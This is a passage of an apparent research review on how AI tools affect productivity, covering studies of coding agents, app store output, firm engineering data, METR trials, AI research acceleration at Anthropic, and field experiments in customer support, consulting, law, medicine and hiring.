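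Demirer similarly suggests in an MIT Sloan article (Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*) that firms use smaller teams, which need less coordination, and have more people work on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

AI can also take over more of the later steps. In the estimated model, doubling the lines of code raises releases by about 8%, while doubling pull requests raises them by about 25%, because fewer human steps remain before release. Autonomous agents already work at the pull request stage, and they raised pull requests by 72%, twice as much as they raised commits. Better code would also help, since reviewers could check it faster.

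### More apps, but no more use

GitHub activity measures what developers do. To see whether the public got more software, Demirer and colleagues collected data from Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome browser's extension store, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

| Store | New products a month, before | New products a month, 2026 | Total use of new products in their first three months |
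|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | flat |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | falling, as it was before agents |

SourceForge showed no acceleration in new projects. In the other stores, a growing share of new products had almost no users. During 2025, the share of new iPhone and iPad apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

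Later figures from the research firm Sensor Tower look much the same. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that the number of new apps in Apple's store doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads grew by 2%. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* puts the number at almost 560,000 in those six months, against 600,000 in the whole of 2025. ("Vibecoding" means building software by describing it to an AI.)

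Many more new apps came out in 2016 than in 2025, though. Tilley (2026) reports in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* that the yearly number fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025. These figures imply almost 900,000 new apps in 2016.

Many of the new apps may be poor, or they may be good apps that nobody can find, since people's attention and the space at the top of search results haven't grown. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. They also have barely a year of data on apps released since agents came into use, and a good app can take longer than three months to reach its users.

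### Do the users of software gain?

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps have done little for consumer surplus. They consider three ways users could have gained. A few new apps might have become big hits, or thousands of niche apps might each have pleased a small group, but either should have raised total use, and they found no increase. People might also have switched to apps that suit them better, which would raise surplus without raising total use. The researchers reject this too, because the share of new apps with hardly any users went up.

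The argument against the third is weak, because a smaller share of a larger total can still be a larger number. Before the rise, Apple's store gained at most 50,000 new apps a month, and about 21% of them reached ten ratings, which is up to 10,500 apps. In spring 2026 it gained 100,000 a month. If 14% of those reach ten ratings, that is 14,000 apps. More apps than before may therefore be reaching a modest audience, even as the typical new app does worse.

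Ratings are also a crude measure of how many people use an app. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. Over five weeks he used AI tools to build one that gathers the news he wants to read. It has had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. Most people never rate the apps they use, so an app like this could easily have fewer than ten ratings. The app would also be useful to Pérez, who had long wanted it, even if nobody else downloaded it.

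Users also gain when prices fall. If someone uses AI to build a free version of a $5 document scanner and all 1,000 of the paid scanner's users switch, total use stays the same but consumer surplus rises by $5,000, at the old seller's expense.

Improvements to existing apps could matter even more, but the usage figures cover only new products in their first three months. If a bank's developers use AI to fix bugs in an app that millions of people already have, the figures miss the benefit to those customers. So the evidence is fairly strong that new apps have not produced a large gain for consumers, but it shows little about software users in general.

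### Private software, quality and newer agents

Most professional programming happens out of public view. Demirer and colleagues checked their method against internal GitHub data and found that it identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025. The others used it only in private repositories. A company's developers may gain less than the study suggests because their code has to pass more checks, or they may gain more because the company can reorganize the work around AI.

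The study also leaves out the programs that organizations build for their own use, which never reach an app store. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), an organization gains by building its own software if the full cost, including checking, hosting, maintenance and the risk of failure, is lower than the cost of buying. For example, a firm that replaces a $10,000-a-year project tracker with an equally good one of its own, at a full cost of $4,000 a year, saves $6,000 a year.

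Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, but it didn't measure how much money these organizations saved or whether the replacements were reliable. The effect on total spending can't be large so far, because purchased software's share of US investment has grown since agents arrived. But customers may benefit without building anything. A firm that could build its own tracker for $4,000 can ask its supplier for a discount, much as a cheap open-weight model limits what a closed lab can charge.

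Demirer and colleagues measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Malo and colleagues cite other research in which an early gain in speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity. Complex code is harder to change, so developers may later spend some of the time they save now on maintenance.

The estimates are also dated, since they cover people who adopted agents in 2025 and stop in early February 2026. Malo and colleagues calculate that the length of programming tasks that leading agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, it would have grown about fivefold between February and December 2026. The newest agents should be able to do more of the testing and reviewing that held up releases in 2025, so developers may well gain more from them than the 30% the study found.

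## Coding tools inside 718 firms and in randomized trials

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied programming inside companies, which Demirer and colleagues had little data on. They used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms wrote considerably more code after adopting AI agents, but the amount of work they finished did not detectably rise.

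The records come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Jellyfish combines GitHub activity with calendars, staff lists, logs of AI use and data from Jira, a program where teams list their tasks. In Jira, an "issue" is a single task, such as fixing a bug, and an "epic" is a whole project or feature. A team resolves an issue once its code is in use, so resolved issues are a much closer measure of finished software than lines of code.

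### Early and late adopters

The firms bought AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. They subtracted the comparison firms' growth from the early adopters' growth, much as Demirer and colleagues did with individual developers.

The comparison is valid only if the two groups of firms would otherwise have grown alike. Chen and Stratton argue that they plausibly would have, because the time a firm takes to buy software depends largely on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects. A firm with a big product launch ahead might still speed up the purchase.

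| Measure | Effect of coding assistants | Effect of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Resolved issues and epics | no detectable rise | no detectable rise |

For assistants (autocomplete and chat tools), only the effect on commits is clearly larger than chance. All the effects of agents on code are.

The gains are far smaller than the 741% increase in lines of code among users of interactive agents in public projects. One reason is that Chen and Stratton measure whole firms, including engineers who never use the tool. If half of a firm's engineers use an agent and produce 46% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by only 23%.

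The estimated effects on finished work are slightly positive, and for agents the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. A 5% gain could easily go undetected, and it would be worth having. At the median developer wage, a 2,080-hour year costs about $134,000, 5% of which is $6,700.

Heavy use of agents can cost much more than that. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites a Fortune report that the heaviest AI user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that could have cost Meta $1.4 million.

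The count of issues would understate progress if each issue had come to involve more work. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a program to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average predicted time didn't change after firms adopted AI. The check doesn't measure whether engineers now solve the same issues better, for example with more thorough tests.

### The review bottleneck

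After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to read. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The weak-link argument predicts this kind of human bottleneck.

Take a team whose reviewers have 24 hours a week between them. Each round of review takes an hour and one pull request in five needs a second round, so 20 pull requests fill the time. Agents then raise the number of pull requests to 24.6 a week. If two in five now need a second round, the average review takes 1.4 hours instead of 1.2, and the reviewers get through only 17. The team writes more code and finishes less of it. (The real firms did better than this, since their finished work held steady or rose slightly.)

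An earlier version of the study covered 500 companies, and Jellyfish's summary said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. That may still be true of the software that customers receive. When a reviewer sends code back, developers fix the problem before release, so drafts can get worse without the product getting worse, but reviewers have to spend more time on them.

### Jobs at the firms

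Chen and Stratton also found no sign that firms used AI to do the same work with fewer people. They measured total employment by counting the people who list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn, and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% from agents. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only falls of more than 13.8%, so firms could have cut one engineering job in ten without the study detecting it.

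The LinkedIn result makes it harder to attribute the 10% fall in information-sector payrolls since late 2022 to agents. But comparing adopters with other firms can't detect job cuts that both groups make. If every software company hires fewer people because its managers expect AI to do the work, both groups shrink together and the estimated effect is zero.

### Trials of the earlier tools

A randomized trial decides by chance who may use the tool, so the busiest or keenest developers don't end up mostly in one group. Cui and colleagues ran three such trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company, giving some of them access to GitHub's Copilot. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that access raised the number of completed tasks by 26% overall, and weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and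 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

The gains went mainly to junior developers. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who already knew their company's code sped up little or not at all.

The gain also depends on the task. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers built a simple web server from scratch, and the gain from Copilot was 55.8%. A new program has no existing code to understand or break, so this is probably close to the best case for a tool of that time.

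METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, got the opposite result in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Its 16 participants were experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks they meant to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had sped them up.

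This was a sound experiment on the tools of early 2025, but it provides little evidence about agents in late 2026. Its result is consistent with the experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which senior developers working on familiar code gained least.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. The table shows the change in the time a task took when the developer could use AI. A minus sign means AI saved time.

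| Trial and group | Change in time per task | 95% confidence interval | Implied change in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR published the figures in February 2026 with a warning that they were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less pay by refusing.

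Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. For example, if ten tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% overall. If a developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 14%, because only two of the remaining seven tasks benefit.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the hardest, the completed ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Others had trouble saying how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

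The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore exclude some of the tasks AI would have helped with most.

METR is considering other designs. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from picking tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part. Giving everyone the same set task would also prevent this, but METR would learn less about developers' ordinary work. Short trials with high pay might persuade more people to work without AI.

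### Agents at Microsoft in early 2026

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied agents without a trial, using Microsoft's records of tens of thousands of its own engineers. They took engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026 and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without the tools, based on colleagues who used neither. The users merged 24% more than estimated over the next four months (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with a made-up starting date in October 2025 and correctly found no effect.

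Code is merged after review, so reviewers at Microsoft evidently approved much of the extra code. Microsoft's engineers had also had access to older AI tools for years, so the 24% is on top of any gains from those tools. But engineers can raise the count by splitting a change into smaller pull requests, and a merged pull request may be far from a finished feature. People who adopt a new tool in its first weeks may also be unusually good at using it.

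The researchers found 25% more merged pull requests in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks with Claude Code. They have a potential conflict of interest in comparing the two tools because they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI.

### Why developers feel so much faster

METR also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

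People can be right about both, because AI changes which tasks they do. Say an engineer uses AI to make a chart in five minutes that would have taken an hour by hand. She worked 12 times as fast. But if the chart was worth only ten minutes of her time, she wouldn't have made it without AI, so she gained five minutes, not 55.

The same problem affects estimates based on records of AI use. In another study, METR had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, but they cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, and some of those tasks may have been like the chart.

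Writing code is also only part of a developer's job. If she spends 30% of her week on it and AI makes that part three times as fast, the week's work takes 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 weeks, so she can do 25% more. The threefold speed-up she notices in coding is therefore consistent with a gain of about a quarter in a trial or in Microsoft's records. Her firm's output may rise by even less if her colleagues can't review the extra work.

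Developers may misjudge how long even their AI-assisted tasks take, as they did in METR's first trial. Waiting for an agent takes less effort than typing, and an hour of easy work can feel shorter.

Studies also disagree because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and counted 187 different indicators of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study uses five. If a tool raised pull requests by 23% and resolved issues by 3%, a study that measured pull requests would report a much larger gain than one that measured resolved issues.

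The results also depend on who is in the sample. Trials lose the enthusiasts who won't give up AI, which lowers their estimates, and company-wide averages include people who hardly use it. Surveys and studies of early adopters are biased upward. Agents therefore probably raised a typical professional's coding output in early 2026 by much more than the 4% METR found for new participants, but by much less than the threefold speed-up people report. The best estimate for that period is the 20–30% increase in pull requests found at Microsoft and in the Jellyfish data, though firms' finished work rose by less.

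### Faster research at Anthropic

The largest reported gains come from the frontier labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools spread, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In a July 2026 note on the website of METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more research each person was getting done. In the simplest version, code and all other work matter equally:

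research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.8. Kwa got similar answers with other assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. But this calculation assumes that new lines are as useful as old ones. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and output rises by a factor of 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also useless, the factor falls to 1.5. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree.

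METR staff then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. They relied partly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

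METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

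Models can improve twice as fast without each engineer producing twice as much. A lab that doubled its research staff, for example, might improve its models faster even if nobody worked any faster. The index also measures how well models do on clearly specified tasks, not how much software the company finishes.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the gain per person could also be larger than the acceleration. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where their labour and these experiments matter equally, discovering better algorithms three times as fast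 with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times as much labour, or perhaps 10 by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

That result depends heavily on the assumed weights. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same threefold increase would take only about five times as much labour. Cotra says Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which roughly fits. But METR reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found the answers were weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

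## Experiments in customer support and other work outside software

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in work other than programming, found that customer-support workers solved 15% more problems an hour once they had an AI assistant. The 5,172 workers in the study answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Their employer sells business software, so the gain was in the software industry but not in programming.

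The assistant ran on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. It read each chat in real time and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best workers.

### The staggered rollout

The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two trainers ran the introductory sessions, so people on the same team started at different times. The economists compared each worker's improvement with that of colleagues who didn't have the assistant, much as Chen and Stratton did with firms. Managers decided who went first, and they chose people who were already solving more problems than the rest. The economists estimated a gain of 15%, but they would have estimated 24% if they had ignored such differences between workers.

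Before the rollout, these workers solved an average of 1.97 problems an hour, and the assistant raised that by 0.30. Chats had averaged 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers also handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed, so on average they didn't get faster by doing worse work.

The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36% in productivity, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and did slightly worse on both measures of quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, who had little to learn from it and may have found it distracting. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six. Faster learning matters in customer support because, by industry estimates, 60% of staff leave each year,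 so there are always many beginners.

Some of the gain came from learning. When the assistant crashed, people who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it, though crashes were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

### A smaller effect at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger randomized trial that used a newer model and found much smaller gains in speed. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support workers on Taobao, its shopping site. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it.

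Workers with access to the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Identifying the problem took an average of 36 seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by only about 8%. Many workers also ignored the assistant. On an average day, a worker used its suggestions in 29% of chats. The researchers estimate that using them in every chat would have made chats 4.1% shorter.

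Customers gave slightly higher ratings with the AI assistant, but about 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, with or without it. The best-rated fifth of workers got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. These workers were handling several chats at once and left each customer waiting longer when they used the assistant.

Both groups did customer support by text chat, but their work differed. The American company's workers spent most of a 40-minute chat finding out what was wrong, the task an assistant can help with most. At Taobao, a chatbot had already handled the simplest requests, and workers spent much of their time on things the assistant couldn't speed up, such as getting a seller to approve a refund.

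### Less time on email

Early experiments on office work gave people a single task. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) summarizes a 2023 trial by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals wrote short documents such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied people doing their ordinary jobs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to about half of 7,137 workers, chosen at random. This Copilot works inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting programs and is different from GitHub's coding tool of the same name. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft.

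| Weekly measure | Average before | Change with access | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours in online meetings | 5.2 | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | no detectable change | no detectable change |

Regular users (those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks) answered as many email conversations as before, so they did the same work in less time.

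A saving of 1.3 hours is about 3% of a 40-hour week. Whether output rises by 3% depends on what people do with the time, which the study couldn't measure. Nearly a quarter of the time regular users saved was outside normal working hours. Workers gained that part as free time, which didn't directly benefit their employers or add to GDP.

A worker can change how she handles email on her own, but she needs her colleagues to agree to shorter meetings. Most workers in the trial had only one or two close colleagues with Copilot. The companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), adds that AI may make meetings more useful, in which case people might choose to hold more of them.

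Small time savings may not raise workers' pay. Imas describes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys on AI use to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations. Two years after ChatGPT came out, chatbots had changed neither earnings nor recorded hours by more than 2%. The records don't measure output, though, so employers or customers may have gained.

### Faster answers and wrong answers

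*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on how AI affected the speed and correctness of work by 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in how to use it.

One assignment had 18 tasks related to inventing a product and bringing it to market. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and spent 25.1% less time on them. Graders rated their work about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

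The other assignment was a brand strategy case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 got it wrong. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but interview notes suggested another. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants found the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the lesson.

If AI had also cut the time on that case by a quarter, a team with AI would finish 133 such cases in the time a team without it needs for 100. It would get 87 right instead of 84 or 85, but 46 wrong instead of 15 or 16. A client who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one would be worse off, even though the consultants produced slightly more correct answers per hour.

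The researchers picked this case to make GPT-4 fail, so the study doesn't show how often consultants meet cases like it. GPT-4 is also old now, and current models would probably solve the case. But users still risk trusting a plausible wrong answer wherever they can't easily check it.

Newer tools have done better in law. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an early trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. In a later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and other colleagues gave 127 law students six tasks. Some used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, some used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and some worked without AI. Both tools clearly improved the quality of the work.

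AI World (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the six tasks. Students with Vincent AI made about as many hallucination-type false statements as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. The participants were students doing set exercises, so the trial doesn't show how much more work a law firm would finish. A firm that bills by the hour would also earn less for a memo that took half the time, unless it raised its rates or found more work, and most of the gain would go to its clients.

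### Doctors' notes and breast scans

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the comparison group, but Microsoft's DAX made no significant difference.

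In one randomized trial of AI scribes, Nabla saved doctors 23 seconds per note and DAX saved 5, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes with Nabla, which is hardly enough to see another patient. A second randomized trial found a saving of about 22 minutes a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Doctors in that trial also felt less exhausted, a benefit that output per hour doesn't measure.

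Studies without random assignment can give larger figures. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared emergency visits with and without a scribe and found that doctors spent 28% less time on notes during the shift with a scribe. Doctors may have used the scribe mainly for patients whose notes were easy to automate, though the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

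AI has saved far more work in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden. In a trial of 105,934 women that Imas describes, half of the women had scans read with AI support, which cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 338 cancers in that group and 262 in the other. The women were split about evenly, so each reading covered roughly 1.8 times as many women as before. (The AI in this trial analyses images and is not a language model.)

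That gain is larger than any found in trials of coding tools in real jobs. But it applies to only one step of screening, and the hospital benefits only if the radiologists have other useful work to do.

### An AI that conducts job interviews

In most of these studies, a person does the work and AI helps. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI that conducts job interviews on its own. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms, on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, the AI interviewed others, and the rest could choose between them. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview, along with test scores, and decided whether to offer a job.

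Among applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, against 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The company therefore needed about 10.3 applications per offer instead of 11.5. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later, so the recruiters don't seem to have made the extra offers to unsuitable people. The 2026 version of the study adds that the people hired through AI interviews were no less productive, according to Jabarian and Henkel. (After the experiment, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruiting company.)

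Hiring didn't get faster with AI. The AI could talk to applicants at any hour, but recruiters took longer to judge interviews they hadn't conducted themselves, and the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7. The time from application to first day at work was 22 days with AI and 19 without, a difference that might be due to chance. Human review was the bottleneck, as it was for the software teams whose agents wrote more code.

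Whether the company saves money depends on what the AI costs. Jabarian and Henkel made rough estimates for three wage levels and three AI prices, assuming a one-time setup cost of $10,000.

| Cost of a human interview | Saving with AI at $1.30 | Saving with AI at $2.06 | Saving with AI at $3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.48 (low wages, as in the Philippines) | $1.18 | $0.42 | −$0.55 |
| $3.50 (middle wages) | $2.20 | $1.44 | $0.47 |
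| $6.37 (high wages) | $5.07 | $4.31 | $3.34 |

In the Philippines, the company would recover the setup cost after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest price and never at the highest.

### Sales and profits

Few trials measure how AI affects a company's income. Imas summarizes seven field experiments that Fang and colleagues ran in online retail from autumn 2023 to summer 2024. AI chatbots for customer service raised sales by 16%, while AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%.

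Higher sales are good for the retailer, but some may come from its competitors. If a customer buys a kettle on one site because its chatbot answered her question, and would otherwise have bought one elsewhere, total kettle sales don't rise. She may still have saved time or chosen a kettle that suits her better.

In an experiment in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small business owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. After five months, the assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly declined by 8–10%.

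The Kenyan result is the reverse of what happened in customer support, where the weakest workers gained most. It also differs from the result of an Argentine experiment in which 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without AI (Cruces and colleagues, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Everyone did better with AI, and the gap between more and less educated people shrank by about 75%. The Argentine participants all had the same clearly stated problem. A shopkeeper has to work out what her problem is, ask about it and decide which advice suits her shop, and someone who already runs a good business may be better at all three.

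Book publishing resembles the app stores in some ways. In a study Imas also reviews, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. The top 1,000 new titles in each category each month were better than before, but the top 100 were not. They estimate that consumer surplus from books could eventually rise by 25–50%. Readers can ignore bad books, so having more of them does little harm if there are also more good ones.

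### How the gains compare with coding

The table separates experiments with set tasks from studies of people's ordinary jobs. The programming figures come from the GitHub Copilot trials in the previous section.

| Work | Set task | Ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | a simple program in about half the time | 26% more completed tasks |
| Office work | 40% less time on short documents | 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, no detectable rise in documents |
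| Customer support | – | 15% more problems solved an hour; 1.1% shorter chats at Alibaba |
| Running a business | higher scores on a business problem | no average change in revenue or profit |
| Consulting | 25% less time, but worse answers on one case | – |
| Law | 38–140% higher productivity | – |
| Doctors' notes | – | 9.5% less time per note, or no change |
| Breast screening | – | 44% fewer readings |

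Programmers gained a lot from these tools, and so did lawyers and office workers when researchers gave them a suitable task. Programming, office work and business have been studied both with set tasks and in ordinary jobs, and the gains were smaller in ordinary jobs. This difference seems to matter at least as much as whether the work was in software. The gains can't be ranked exactly because the studies measured different things, such as time spent on a document (40% less) and the number of readings of a scan (44% fewer).

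The comparison mostly covers older tools. The 20–30% increase in pull requests at Microsoft and the Jellyfish firms came from agents, whereas most of the trials in other occupations tested assistants from 2020 to 2024. These trials can't show whether gains in coding have since become larger than those in other occupations, or whether the newest agents help lawyers and office workers just as much.

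Fruits and Stout report that Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators work with models trained with different amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the time per task by 12.3% and raised the translators' earnings per minute by 16.1%. At that rate, two tenfold increases would cut a one-hour translation to about 46 minutes. Trials of older models therefore probably understate what current ones can do on the same tasks.

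### Which kinds of work gain most

The economist Daron Acemoglu distinguishes tasks with a clear, checkable result from tasks that depend on judgement and context, and expects AI to help much more with the first kind. A programmer can run her code to see whether it works, but a consultant may wait a year to find out whether a brand strategy was right, and by then many other things will have affected sales. The consultants' mistakes and the success of the legal tool that looks up its sources both fit this account. But a program that passes its tests may still not do what its users need, which is one reason software teams spend so long on review.

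AI is also easier to apply to work that already exists in digital form. Support chats leave a complete record of what the worker wrote and whether it solved the problem, so a developer can train a model on good and bad examples. An assistant can read an email thread, but it has no record of a conversation in the corridor.

Repetition affects the gains from AI in more than one way. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, AI cut the time spent on the most common problems by about 10%, on moderately rare ones by 14% and on the rarest by 11%. Workers already knew the answers to common problems, and the assistant had too few examples of the rarest ones to learn from. In the job interviews, repetition helped because dozens of recruiters had been asking the same questions in different ways. The AI was more consistent and covered more of the required topics, which gave the people making hiring decisions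 better information.

Programming has all three features, but so do many other jobs, including parts of bookkeeping, insurance and translation. Coding may also be ahead because AI developers have worked hardest on it. Imas cites a study by Wang and colleagues of 43 sets of tests for AI agents, in which computer and mathematical work dominates even though it makes up only 7.6% of US employment. Legal work, about 70% of which is digital, accounts for 0.3% of the tests.

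## What executives and workers report, industry by industry

Surveys can ask people in every industry what AI has done for them, whereas experiments cover only a few occupations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 senior executives, mostly chief financial officers, at American firms around the end of 2025. The executives' answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.6% in 2025 and would add 1.8% in 2026.

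### How the answers become productivity figures

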